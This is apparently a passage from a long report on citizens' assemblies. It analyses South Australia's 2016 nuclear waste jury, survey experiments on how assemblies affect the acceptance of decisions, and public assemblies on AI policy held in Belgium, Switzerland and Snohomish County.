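South Australia had no nuclear power stations, but its government asked a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, whether the state should expand its role in the nuclear industry beyond mining uranium. In May 2016 the commission favored storing high-level waste from other countries, which it estimated could earn the state about 100 billion Australian dollars. Green, in *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, writes that the plan involved 138,000 tonnes of high-level and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste. Green edits an anti-nuclear newsletter and accuses the commission of a pro-nuclear bias, but notes that it rejected, on economic grounds, almost everything else it considered.

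The government then held two citizens' juries. The first, with about 50 members, identified the issues the public should discuss. The second had about 350 members, who met over three weekends in October and November to consider under what circumstances, if any, the state could take the waste. On November 6 they gave their report to the premier, Jay Weatherill. Two-thirds did not want to pursue the idea "under any circumstances", and one-third would have pursued it under conditions set out in the report.

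World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* lists three reasons for the jury's rejection: members thought they had too little information to vote yes, Aboriginal people had not consented, and members were not confident in the economic case. SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal* reports that members also doubted the government could build, run and regulate such a site properly. InDaily (2016) interpreted the jury's report as showing a lack of faith in the royal commission's whole concept.

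A lack of information would normally justify saying "not yet", so it can't by itself explain why two-thirds of jurors ruled out the plan whatever the circumstances. Distrust and the lack of Aboriginal consent explain this better, because more studies by the same government would not have answered either objection. Even with better economists, Weatherill's officials could not have made jurors believe that the state would manage dangerous waste well for generations.

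### How the plan died

Weatherill had not promised to obey the jury. He said the debate was not over and he had to consider all community views, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). He later proposed a referendum. But a week after the verdict, the leader of the opposition Liberal Party, Steven Marshall, declared the plan dead. Nigel McBride, the head of the lobby group Business SA, agreed that the jury and the Liberals had killed it. In 2017 Weatherill also called it dead and said his Labor Party would not pursue it in government, according to an anti-nuclear article reposted on linksunten.

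The jury therefore had no power to stop the plan, but its verdict made it much easier to oppose. Weatherill needed the opposition's support because no country would sign a contract to send waste for decades to a state whose next government might refuse it. The jury gave the opposition political cover to reject a project that promised the state a great deal of money, just as an assembly in Ireland had given nervous politicians cover to change the law.

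### Was the jury badly run?

McBride blamed the method, saying in SBS's *Nuclear dump 'too complex for SA jury'* that juries were better suited to local matters such as speed limits than to something so complicated. One juror agreed that the subject was too complex but still thought the result reflected the community's negative feelings about the plan.

This complaint has some merit. The Australian jury heard from more than 100 witnesses in three weekends, so members had little time to question any of them closely. The jurors themselves said they lacked information. The Korean panel met for fewer days, but its members had a month to study at home, and the organizers tested what they learned.

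But two of the jurors' main objections did not depend on technical knowledge. Ordinary people can judge whether Aboriginal communities have consented, and they have as much experience as anyone of how well their government keeps its promises. The witnesses included experts on economics and safety and people from the nuclear industry, so they were not all critics of the plan. Any bias from the government's sponsorship would have favored the plan, and Green accuses the government of using the jury to manufacture support.

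A more serious doubt is whether the jurors were typical. *Loud and Clear*, a campaign document against the plan, reports that statewide support stayed at 48 to 49 percent despite a government publicity campaign. Only about a third of jurors were in favor, even with conditions. Either members turned against the plan as they learned about it or opponents were more willing to serve. Nobody can say which mattered more without a survey of members' opinions at the start.

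The Irish abortion assembly gives a rough idea of how much a skew could matter. Its 88 voting members included about 12 fewer opponents of abortion than a representative panel would have had. The same proportion of the Australian jury would be about 48 people. If those 48 had supported the plan instead of opposing it, about 165 of the 350 jurors, or 47 percent, would have been in favor, which is close to the statewide figure but not a majority. A skewed panel could explain why the defeat was so heavy, but only a skew larger than the Irish one could explain the defeat itself.

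### Why the two panels answered differently

| | South Korea | South Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Finish or cancel two reactors | When, if ever, to import nuclear waste |
| Effect of saying no | Lose the money already spent | Carry on as before |
| Trust | Many doubts about the industry, but both sides helped prepare the evidence | Strong doubts about the government that would run the site |
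| Evidence | One book with a chapter from each side, lectures and a forum | A royal commission's report and more than 100 witnesses |
| Promise to obey | Yes | No |
| What the leader had wanted | Cancel | Import |
| Answer | Finish | No |

The status quo probably explains much of what the two panels decided. Koreans already lived with nuclear power, and construction of the reactors had begun. Australians were asked to accept other countries' waste, a very long commitment they could avoid by refusing. Each panel chose the option that changed less, though the Korean members also voted for a gradual move away from nuclear power.

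A later Korean case fits this explanation. In 2020 a panel of people living around the Wolseong nuclear plant considered whether to build more storage for its spent fuel. Without the storage, the plant faced a shutdown. Support rose from 58.6 percent at the orientation to 81.4 percent about three weeks later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown... Reexamination Committee "81.4% Support Expansion"*. People will evidently accept nuclear waste in some circumstances, particularly if it is already there and the local economy depends on the plant. But the large majority did not satisfy opponents, who called the process invalid because it had left out residents of the nearby city of Ulsan, as Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* reports.

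Trust mattered in a different way in each country. Koreans who distrusted the nuclear industry could read its opponents' chapter and watch them cross-examine its experts. South Australians would have had to trust the government to manage the site long after the jury finished, so even balanced evidence might not have reassured them. The Korean government's promise to follow the citizens' decision is less likely to explain why the two groups reached different answers, but it helps explain why Korea settled the matter in days while the Australian plan remained under discussion into the following year.

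### What this means for an expert-favored policy

Even a fair assembly may reject a policy that experts favor and the government wants ratified. Polls may not predict this well. In South Korea, the panel's final split was close to the initial split among people with an opinion, but in South Australia the jury was far more hostile to the proposal than the public was. An official inquiry's approval did not persuade the jury, because many jurors doubted the people who would have to carry out the inquiry's advice.

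Organizers could reduce the risk that members reject a policy by asking only how to carry it out or by choosing sympathetic witnesses. But the public has little reason to give weight to the members' approval if they had no chance to refuse. Moon's acceptance of a result he had campaigned against was better evidence of an honest process than any statement about fairness, although by then he may have wanted a way out of an expensive promise.

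A promise to follow an assembly's decision makes most sense when the government could accept either answer. Moon could finish two reactors and still pursue his phase-out. A government that considers a policy essential can't honestly make that promise, and should tell members before they start that their advice isn't binding. It could also involve the public earlier. South Australia's second jury met only after the royal commission had developed its plan, when members could set conditions but had little chance to redesign it. If the government had first asked Aboriginal communities and the wider public what would make any such site acceptable, it might have found a version that people could support, or learned much sooner that none existed.

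## What people outside the assembly think: surveys and experiments

Moon Jae-in accepted the Korean panel's vote to finish two reactors, but nobody knows how opponents of nuclear power would have reacted if he had broken his promise without a panel. The other cases have the same problem, because no country made the same decision both with and without an assembly. Researchers try to address this with survey experiments, in which people read randomly varied descriptions of an invented decision.

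In these experiments, people who dislike a decision are slightly more willing to accept it if the authorities followed an assembly's recommendation. Most of that gain disappears if the authorities ignored the assembly. In a Belgian experiment, people were less accepting when the authorities ignored the assembly than when there was no assembly.

### Losing with and without an assembly

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova 2022) reports a typical experiment of this kind, with 1,309 adults in Ireland. Respondents read about a plan to pay every adult €200 a week in place of most other welfare benefits, and said whether they agreed with it. They then read how the country had decided. A third read that no assembly had taken part, a third that an assembly had agreed with them, and a third that an assembly had disagreed with them. Half of the respondents read that parliament had made the final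 decision, and the other half that voters had made it in a referendum.

The final decision always went against the respondent, because people who get the outcome they want tend to accept it however it was made. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. Each respondent read a randomly assigned version, so the groups should be alike in everything else, and any sizable gap between their ratings must come from the text. In the Irish exit poll, by contrast, voters who knew about the assembly may also have differed in other ways from voters who did not.

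The average ratings in the six groups, calculated from the researchers' regression, were as follows.

| How the country decided | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, no assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, against an assembly's advice | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament, following an assembly's advice | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum, no assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, against an assembly's advice | 6.9 | 7.0 |
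| Referendum, in line with an assembly's advice | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Across parliamentary and referendum decisions, an assembly raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points and acceptance by 0.58 when the decision matched its advice. Holding a referendum raised them more, by about 1.5 and 1.2 points. People on the losing side rated a referendum with no assembly higher than a parliamentary decision that followed an assembly's advice exactly. If this holds elsewhere, the members of the French climate convention who refused to send their practical measures to a referendum gave up the more effective way to win over opponents.

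A gain of 0.58 points is modest given how much individual ratings varied (the standard deviation was 2.58). If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen loser who had read about an assembly whose advice prevailed would be more accepting than one who had read about no assembly about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. For a referendum, the figure is about 63.

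The assembly changed answers only among people who distrusted politicians. Those who rated their trust in politicians at 6 or more out of 10 gave much the same answers with or without an assembly. This is good news for a government whose main problem is distrust, since the assembly affected the people such a government most needs to reach. It affected people with strong opinions on the payment about as much as people with weak ones.

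### When the government ignores the advice

Irish respondents who read about an overruled assembly rated the process 0.45 points fairer than those who read about no assembly, despite having particular reason to be angry: the assembly had always agreed with them, and they lost anyway. Their acceptance of the outcome was 0.14 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Whether politicians or voters had overruled the assembly also made no clear difference.

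In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) got a very different result in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They asked 3,102 people to rank eight transport policies, such as building bicycle lanes. Some respondents then read newspaper-style articles about 50 randomly selected citizens whom the Flemish government had asked how to spend an extra €10 million. The group recommended two of the policies, and the government adopted both, one or neither, depending on the article. Other respondents read that the government had chosen two policies without an assembly.

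The Irish and Flemish researchers used scales of different lengths, so the table converts their results to points on a 0-to-100 scale. Each figure is the change compared with a decision made without an assembly.

| | Ireland | Flanders |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, advice followed | +10 | +11 |
| Acceptance, advice followed | +6 | +8 |
| Fairness, advice ignored | +5 | −11 |
| Acceptance, advice ignored | +1 | −9 |

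The benefits of following an assembly are almost the same in the two experiments, which makes them more believable. The effects of ignoring one differ so much that a difference in design probably explains it, possibly the choice of comparison group. Everyone in the Irish experiment first read that the question could go to an assembly, including the comparison group, who then read that none had taken part. Some of that group may have felt cheated, and a low score there would make even an ignored assembly look good. The Flemish comparison group read an article that never mentioned an assembly. That is closer to real life, where few people notice that a government has not convened one, so the Flemish warning about ignoring an assembly deserves to be taken seriously.

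The Flemish government in the story had also convened the assembly, so dropping the assembly's advice looked like bad faith. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an earlier experiment by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, in which one person divided $20, kept $17 and gave the respondent $3. Respondents who had been allowed to speak before the decision thought the split was less fair than those who had not.

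Governments usually adopt only some of an assembly's recommendations. In the Flemish study, when the government adopted one of the two policies, support was 0.15 to 0.32 points lower on a seven-point scale than with no assembly, depending on the question. The researchers had not planned this comparison and advise caution about it.

A rough calculation suggests that a typical assembly with typical uptake would do little for public acceptance, even if everyone heard about it. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 cases in which all recommendations were carried out in about 40% of cases, some in 50% and none in 10%. On the seven-point scale, full adoption raised acceptance by 0.45 points and no adoption lowered it by 0.53. Weighting these effects by how often each outcome occurred, and using the range above for partial adoption, gives an average effect between −0.03 and +0.05. The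 calculation treats all partial adoption alike, although a government that adopts 20 of 23 recommendations may get more credit than one that adopts one of two.

These results bear most directly on governments that adopt only the proposals they like. The French government could truthfully say that it had adopted many of the climate convention's proposals in some form, but the public may still have viewed it less favorably than if it had never asked for them. Macron had promised to pass everything "without filter", and the French surveys found that criticism of the convention grew as it became clear that he would not keep his promise. However, people who had heard that promise had more reason to be disappointed than the Flemish respondents, who read that the advice was not binding.

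### A fair process compared with the preferred outcome

People may also accept a decision because it gives them what they want, so the effect of an assembly should be compared with the effect of getting the preferred outcome. *Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2020) reports 12 experiments that made this comparison with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. In all 12, people rated a process that involved citizens as fairer than one that left the decision to representatives, even when the decision went against them.

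Only the three Dutch experiments involved people chosen by lottery. Respondents watched a short cartoon in which their town either left a decision to its council or asked 40 randomly selected residents to discuss it for a day and then did what the majority of them wanted. The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* reports the following effects on perceived fairness, again on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Decision | Respondents | Effect of the citizen forum | Effect of winning |
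|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to open a center for 150 Syrian refugees | 796 | +9 | +13 |
| Whether to hire more police or more social workers | 760 | +24 | +4 |
| Whether to cut police or social workers | 915 | +7 | +9 |

The forum mattered far more than winning when the town was choosing between two benefits, probably because people had little to lose. Winning mattered somewhat more on the refugee center and the cuts, where people had more to lose.

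In a hypothetical town of 100 residents, 60 oppose the refugee center and 40 want it. The baseline is the fairness score that a loser would give if the council decided alone. Winners give a score 13 points higher, so when the council decides alone, the town's average is 5.2 points above the baseline if it opens the center and 7.8 points above if it refuses. If a forum recommends the center and the council then opens it, all 100 residents give a score 9 points higher than they would have without the forum, which raises the average to 14.2 points above the baseline. By this measure, holding a forum raises perceived fairness more than giving the majority what it wants.

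This finding does not show that a forum would settle a dispute over a refugee center. Respondents were rating the fairness of the process, which a forum would be expected to affect, and a resident can think the council behaved properly but still campaign to close the center. In the Irish experiment, an assembly whose advice was followed raised acceptance only about 60 percent as much as it raised perceived fairness.

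This distinction also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the research. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that democratic governments can gain little acceptance by changing their procedures, because people care most about whether they like the outcome. Werner and Marien took their nine Swedish experiments from the same research, but looked at fairness and compared each process with ordinary decisions by representatives. Both conclusions can be right, because involving citizens makes a process look fairer than leaving it to politicians, but people still care more about the outcome. In the largest Swedish experiment, involving citizens raised perceived fairness by 12 points, while getting the outcome they wanted raised it by 26.

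*The Resilient Effect of Process on Perceived Fairness and Legitimacy*, a preprint on where to build wind turbines, reports a similar ratio. State control and limited public input made the permits seem less legitimate, but this effect was about half as large as the effect of getting the preferred outcome.

*Citizen assemblies can enhance political feasibility of ambitious climate policies*, by Kuntze and Fesenfeld, compares the effect of an assembly with the effect of changing the policy itself. The researchers asked 624 Germans to choose between two climate policy packages, four times each. They randomly varied each package's proposer and mix of measures to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose the package.

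| Feature of the package | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| A citizens' assembly proposed it, not the federal government | +6.5 points |
| An expert panel proposed it, not the federal government | +7.7 points |
| Subsidies make climate-friendly products about 30% cheaper | About +16 points |
| High public investment in clean technology | +13.7 points |
| Strict limits, such as meat-free days and driving bans in city centers | −7 to −8 points |

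An assembly's backing would raise public support for a policy by almost as much as strict limits on driving and meat would lower it. Adding a subsidy would raise support by twice the amount lost to the limits. This supports the redesign route, since an assembly that persuades a government to add the subsidy may win more consent through the subsidy than through its endorsement.

The expert panel did at least as well as the assembly, which weakens the case for using an assembly to make expert advice acceptable. Respondents may mainly have welcomed a proposer other than the government. But Kuntze and Fesenfeld excluded people who did not believe in climate change, and 81 percent of the respondents said they trusted climate scientists. An assembly might have a clearer advantage among people who distrust the experts, but the study could not test that. In 41 follow-up interviews, people often preferred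 an assembly and an expert panel working together because they did not fully trust either one alone.

### Losers' consent after a real assembly

In 2022, a climate assembly of 100 people in Luxembourg called for stricter policies. *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,777 residents that November, soon after parliament had debated the assembly's report. The survey covered five of the assembly's 56 recommendations, including higher carbon taxes, fewer farm animals and lower speed limits. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with each one and how acceptable it would be for the authorities to carry it out.

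Each additional point of agreement with the recommendations was associated with 0.88 more points of acceptance. Across the whole sample, people's opinion of citizens' assemblies made no clear difference to acceptance. But among people who disagreed with the recommendations, those who thought well of assemblies were more willing to see the recommendations carried out. Paulis and colleagues take this as evidence that assemblies can foster losers' consent. The pattern also held when they used opinions of assemblies from an earlier survey, taken before anyone knew the recommendations.

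The result is still a correlation. People who think well of assemblies may be more trusting or easygoing in general, although the researchers adjusted for several political attitudes. The questions on agreement and acceptance were also so similar, and so close together in the survey, that the answers would probably have matched closely on any subject.

The averages are less encouraging than the correlation. Average acceptance was lower than average agreement for all five recommendations. Respondents gave the carbon tax on individuals 4.7 for agreement and 4.5 for acceptance, and a compulsory reduction in livestock 3.7 and 3.5. If many people had accepted policies they disliked because an assembly had recommended them, average acceptance should have been higher than average agreement. Some people may have done this, but too few to raise the average that far.

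The Flemish experiment had a similar result. When the government followed the assembly's recommendations, the gain in acceptance was not statistically significant among people who got the policies they least wanted. Few people were in this group, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. But these are the people a government most needs to win over, and there is only weak evidence that an assembly does so.

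Hearing from people on the other side might help more than learning about the procedure. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, report an experiment in which 181 people saw decisions go against them on subjects such as the minimum wage. Some had first used a display to hear other participants describe the experiences behind their opinions, which an AI interviewer had recorded. They rated the decisions as more legitimate than the others did. The experiment was small and did not involve an assembly, but an assembly could publish its members' reasons and experiences in much the same way.

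### Whether voters follow the advice

The guidance route requires people to come to agree with a decision, not just accept it. Suiter, Saude and McNally (2025), in *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy misperceptions*, tested whether reading about an assembly changes opinions. In 2023 they asked 5,556 people in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland how far they agreed with two statements, one that climate policies are harmful and one that these policies are ineffective because technology will fix the problem. Most respondents then read about an invented climate assembly and answered again.

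Reading about the assembly made little difference to most people's opinions. No version of the text changed opinion on whether climate policies are harmful. On the second statement, only the version saying that anyone could watch the assembly and send in questions had a measurable average effect. It shifted opinion by 0.12 points on a ten-point scale, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Strong climate sceptics moved slightly more, by about 1.8 percent of the scale, when the text stressed that members reflected the makeup of society.

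The message may have been partly to blame. Respondents read that the assembly had found that money and profit motivated many bad-faith arguments for delaying climate action. Someone who already doubted climate policy could easily take that as an insult, and the message gave no reason to think the policies work.

Oregon's one-page guides for voters have had a much larger effect. In the 2010 experiment on mandatory minimum sentences, support was about 27 points lower among voters who had read the page. The Oregon panel addressed one specific measure and explained what it would do. Many voters had probably not thought much about the subject, whereas people have more settled opinions on climate policy.

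Even with an effect this large, lowering support for a measure from two-thirds to half would have required about 63 percent of voters to read the page and react as the people in the experiment did. The page reaches every registered household, but inside a pamphlet that many people will never open.

Canada's referendums on electoral reform offer a cruder comparison. British Columbia's proposal won 57.7 percent of the vote in 2005, when many voters still remembered the assembly well, but only 39 percent in 2009, when fewer did. Ontario held a similar assembly, but fewer voters knew about it, and only about 37 percent supported its proposal in 2007.

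That fits the guidance route, but three votes aren't enough to establish it. British Columbia's proposal let voters rank individual candidates, while Ontario's would have added members from party lists, which opponents said would give party leaders more power. British Columbians also had a recent reason to want change, because one party had won 77 of the 79 seats in 2001.

### Does the lottery itself matter?

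Evidence is mixed on whether random selection earns the public's trust, although admirers of assemblies often assume it does. Germann and colleagues cite studies that found divided opinions about selection by lottery in Belgium and Northern Ireland. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien, in *How minipublics can help democracy*, argue that trust depends on whether outsiders see the members as people like themselves, which a lottery makes more likely but does not guarantee.

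*Is sortition the ideal?* (2026) reports two experiments in Britain in which climate assemblies got more public support when organizers deliberately recruited from particular groups than when they selected members purely by chance. Organizers often do this to include the people a policy would hit hardest. The wider public might therefore trust an assembly on a waste site more if it had extra seats for nearby residents, or one on a fuel tax if it had extra seats for people who drive long distances to work. Those seats would make the assembly less representative of the country, and opponents who lost could complain that organizers had chosen which side would win. The experiments did not include opponents making that complaint.

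### What the experiments leave out

Researchers worry most about realism. *Climate assemblies and the public*, a study of opinion on Britain's and Scotland's climate assemblies, notes that much of the research rests on hypothetical results. In the Irish experiment, nobody's taxes or benefits depended on the answer. Someone who accepts losing an imaginary payment of €200 a week might react differently to losing a real one. The experiments also measure opinions within minutes, while a government needs people to keep accepting a policy for years.

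Respondents in the experiments also have to read about the assembly, whereas real voters may never hear of it. Even so, 22 percent of respondents in Ireland could not correctly say afterwards whether an assembly had been involved, and 34 percent of those who had read about one could not recall what it had recommended. The experimental results were similar among the roughly 40 percent who remembered everything.

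Low awareness would greatly reduce the effect. In France, only 23 percent of people knew in the autumn of 2020 that the climate convention had published measures. If the Irish gain of 0.58 points out of 10 applied only to people who knew this, the average gain across the population would be about 0.13 points. If 66 percent had heard of the assembly, as in the Irish exit poll of 2018, the average gain would be about 0.38 points.

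The invented assemblies also face no attacks from politicians who call them rigged or campaign groups that object to the choice of witnesses. Real assemblies on contested subjects do, and people on the losing side are the most likely to believe these attacks. Among Irish voters who had heard of the abortion assembly, 21 percent of those who voted No believed that only supporters of repeal had taken part. An assembly can't do much to reconcile losers who think it was rigged, so the gains in the experiments are probably closer to an upper limit than to what a government should expect.

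The losses from ignoring an assembly may be more likely to carry over to real politics than the gains from following one. A government that follows an assembly's advice has to publicize this itself, and people who distrust the government may not believe it. When a government drops the advice, its opponents have a strong incentive to tell the public, as the leader of Sinn Féin did after the Irish referendums of 2024.

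## Citizens' assemblies on AI held so far

Several panels chosen by lottery have considered AI. They mostly discussed how people, employers and public bodies should use it, and said little about whether companies should build more powerful systems, or how fast. The governments and universities that organized these panels could not have controlled how fast frontier AI develops on their own, and none had promised to follow the members' recommendations.

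| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Snohomish County, US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened it | Foreign ministry, for Belgium's EU presidency | University AI center, with the University of Geneva | Non-profit, with the county council's support |
| Question | How should AI develop in Europe? | Members chose the issues | How should the county government use AI? |
| Members | 60 | 40 | 29 or 40 |
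| Time | Three weekends | Four days | Three weekends |
| Result | Nine "key messages" | 20 proposals | 35 recommendations |
| Official response | Comments at a closing ceremony | None reported | Council received the report and said it would consider it |

### Belgium's EU presidency

In the first half of 2024, Belgium chaired the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, used the occasion to convene a citizens' panel and chose AI as the topic because it had become so prominent.

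The ministry's organizers sent 16,200 letters, and 1,170 people (7 percent) agreed to take part, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's report on the panel, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). Half of the letters went to people in a less favorable social and economic position, who accept such invitations less often. Even so, people with no more than a lower secondary education made up 16 percent of the panel, short of the 22 percent target.

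Organizers asked the 60 members how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Members began by seeing demonstrations of 15 existing AI applications and saying what they thought and felt about them. Experts then responded to the subjects members had raised. The organizers left out explanations of how the technology works, on the grounds that members' expertise was social and human. That choice is defensible for a discussion of schools or jobs, but it would be a poor one for a discussion of whether developers can control their systems, because members would have to choose which expert to believe without understanding the technology.

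Members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested taxing companies' profits from AI. They thought a few mostly foreign companies had too much power over the technology. They wanted people involved at every stage of decisions such as medical diagnoses and loans. They were surprised that the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, treated deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as low-risk, and asked for stricter treatment.

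The request about deepfakes came too late to affect the act. *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) points out that EU institutions had already finished negotiating it, and that the European Parliament held its final debate a few weeks after the panel's first weekend. When the panel finished, the presidency acknowledged in a press release, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the act. South Australia's second nuclear jury had also met too late to redesign the plan it was judging.

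Officials, companies and civil society groups gave their reactions at a ceremony on May 25, 2024. Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, said AI had great potential but should "leave no one behind" (AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BEEU final event*). Members had used the same phrase in their report to mean a right of access to AI throughout Europe. The coordinator of the presidency, Hendrik Van De Velde, said society must be heard on such subjects (Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*).

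One of the organizers, Maarten Demarsin, had told Wetherall-Grujić that it would be an amazing success if the EU considered the findings in its AI plans, or if a later presidency held its own assembly. The EU could consider the findings without adopting any of them. Members expected more, and wrote that decision makers now had to do their share of the work. They also complained that the Belgian media had shown little interest in them, so few Belgians can have taken the panel as a guide.

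### Did the panel only endorse EU policy?

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) argue that the panel served to build support for existing policy, which they think large technology companies had shaped through lobbying. By "citizenwashing" they mean creating the illusion that a policy has the backing of ordinary people. They observed this panel and another that the European Commission held on virtual worlds in 2023. The consultancy Missions Publiques organized both, and members at both learned about the technology through demonstrations that resembled a trade show.

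Petit and Oleart accept that a panel may honestly agree with a government. They object that the organizers' framing made agreement likely, and that the result lent public authority to policies that companies had influenced.

The panel's recommendations on investment support this argument. Members wanted governments and private funds to spend more on AI and suggested relaxing public investment law for it, which was close to what the EU already intended. People who have just seen a series of working products may well want more of them.

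But members also called for a fresh look at the economic system, criticized monopolies and objected to part of a law that the presidency had just helped to complete. A panel fully steered by its organizers would have been very unlikely to do that. The criticism applies better to what happened afterwards. The presidency could say it had consulted the public, but it didn't have to explain why it rejected the members' more awkward requests. The Dutch government later had to give such explanations for its climate assembly.

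### A Swiss assembly run by AI researchers

In 2025 the University of Geneva and the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. The center and a foundation paid for it. The organizers first sent a questionnaire about AI to 7,000 random addresses. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organizers drew 40 of these by lottery, adjusting for age, sex, education and political position.

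The 177 volunteers were only 2.5 percent of the people invited, so they could easily have been unusual in their attitude to AI. The organizers' questionnaire had asked how people felt about AI, so they could have corrected for this, as South Korea's committee on the nuclear reactors did. But they don't list opinion of AI among their selection criteria.

The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. Participants heard from experts and two members of the national parliament, then identified eight groups of issues and narrowed them to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human from AI creations, and responsible use. Their 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for works made by people, and a task force against cybercrime.

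Members also asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. An AI research center had organized the assembly and supplied its main expert, Marcel Salathé, so a critic could easily call the recommendation self-serving. Members may also have just thought it a good idea, since 57 percent of the people surveyed trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is good evidence that they felt free to disagree, but it will do little to reassure an outsider who suspects that the experts' selection of material influenced them.

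The organizers had no authority over policy. They describe the proposals as a basis for academic and political discussion. Their February 2026 report mentions no response from the Swiss government.

### Snohomish County's rules for its own use of AI

The assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, came closer to having an audience that could act. In 2025 two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, reported that city officials in the region were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The county council then passed a resolution supporting an assembly on how the county should use AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the non-profit Civic Genius sent 15,000 invitations.

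Accounts differ on how many people took part. The National Civic League, which supported the project, says 40 residents began work in early May 2026, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40. Reporters who attended counted 29, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). The lower figure is probably right for the final day, because one proposal received 79 percent, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no possible count out of 40. If 40 people started, more than a quarter had left by the end, compared with three of the 60 members of Belgium's panel.

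According to New America, the 29 members worked more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 35 hours each. They heard from law and technology professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They also acted out scenes, including one in which an automated system fails to understand that a caller is reporting a heart attack. Some were annoyed to learn that the county already had a long list of AI tools, one of which suggests questions for emergency operators to ask callers.

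A recommendation needed 80 percent of the vote to pass, compared with 75 percent in the Dutch climate assembly. *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed. Members wanted people to make all final decisions. They also wanted the county to tell residents whenever they were dealing with an AI system and to give them legal recourse if it leaked their data. They proposed an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county staff, which would classify each system by risk and arrange audits. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* also lists training for county employees.

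The proposal that received 79 percent would have committed the county to using AI as a tool for employees, not as a replacement for a whole department or type of job. If all 29 members voted, it failed by one vote. Members had good reason to argue over it, because the county would have to pay for both the AI system and the staff whose work it did. The final report also listed unsuccessful proposals that won more than half the vote, which helped because a council that looked only at the 35 successful recommendations would miss the strong support for protecting jobs.

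No county employees addressed the assembly. A county spokesperson said the executive had kept them away to protect the independence of the process. Nate Nehring, a council member who had sponsored the resolution, would have preferred to send IT staff. They might have given officials some influence over the outcome, but they could also have told members which ideas the county already followed and which it could not carry out. Members could have heard them as witnesses and then deliberated without them.

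Members presented their report to the council on July 8, 2026. A few days later, the local newspaper reported that the council had recognized their work (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Jared Mead, another council member, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. New America's announcement for a public event about the assembly that November doesn't mention any recommendation the council had adopted by then.

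If the council acts, it will be partly because the request was easy to satisfy. The county can change how its own staff use AI, and many of the recommendations, such as disclosing AI-written emails, would cost little. Mead also said that most elected officials, himself included, knew very little about how their governments used AI. A council that wants guidance will accept it more readily than one that has already settled on a policy.

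### A national poll and a Scottish event

In October 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll with 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the participants discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on AI, and researchers compared their answers with those of control groups. The law regulates software that makes predictions and decisions about people. The poll did not focus on generative AI, which produces text and images, so it had little to do with frontier AI.

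In spring 2026, the University of Edinburgh held a one-day event that it called a stakeholder assembly. According to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. This was not a citizens' assembly, because a gathering of people with a professional interest in a subject can't show what a cross-section of the public would conclude.

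Participants wanted private companies to show a public benefit before using Scottish health data, and new commercial data centers to set up trusts to share the gains with local communities. They also recommended that the British government create a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee called for a national citizens' assembly on AI (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

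### Exercises run by AI companies

AI companies began consulting the public at about the same time as governments, though not always through deliberation. Meta's "community forums" came closest to a mini-public. The second forum was a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A Stanford lab organized it with Meta and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy (Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*).

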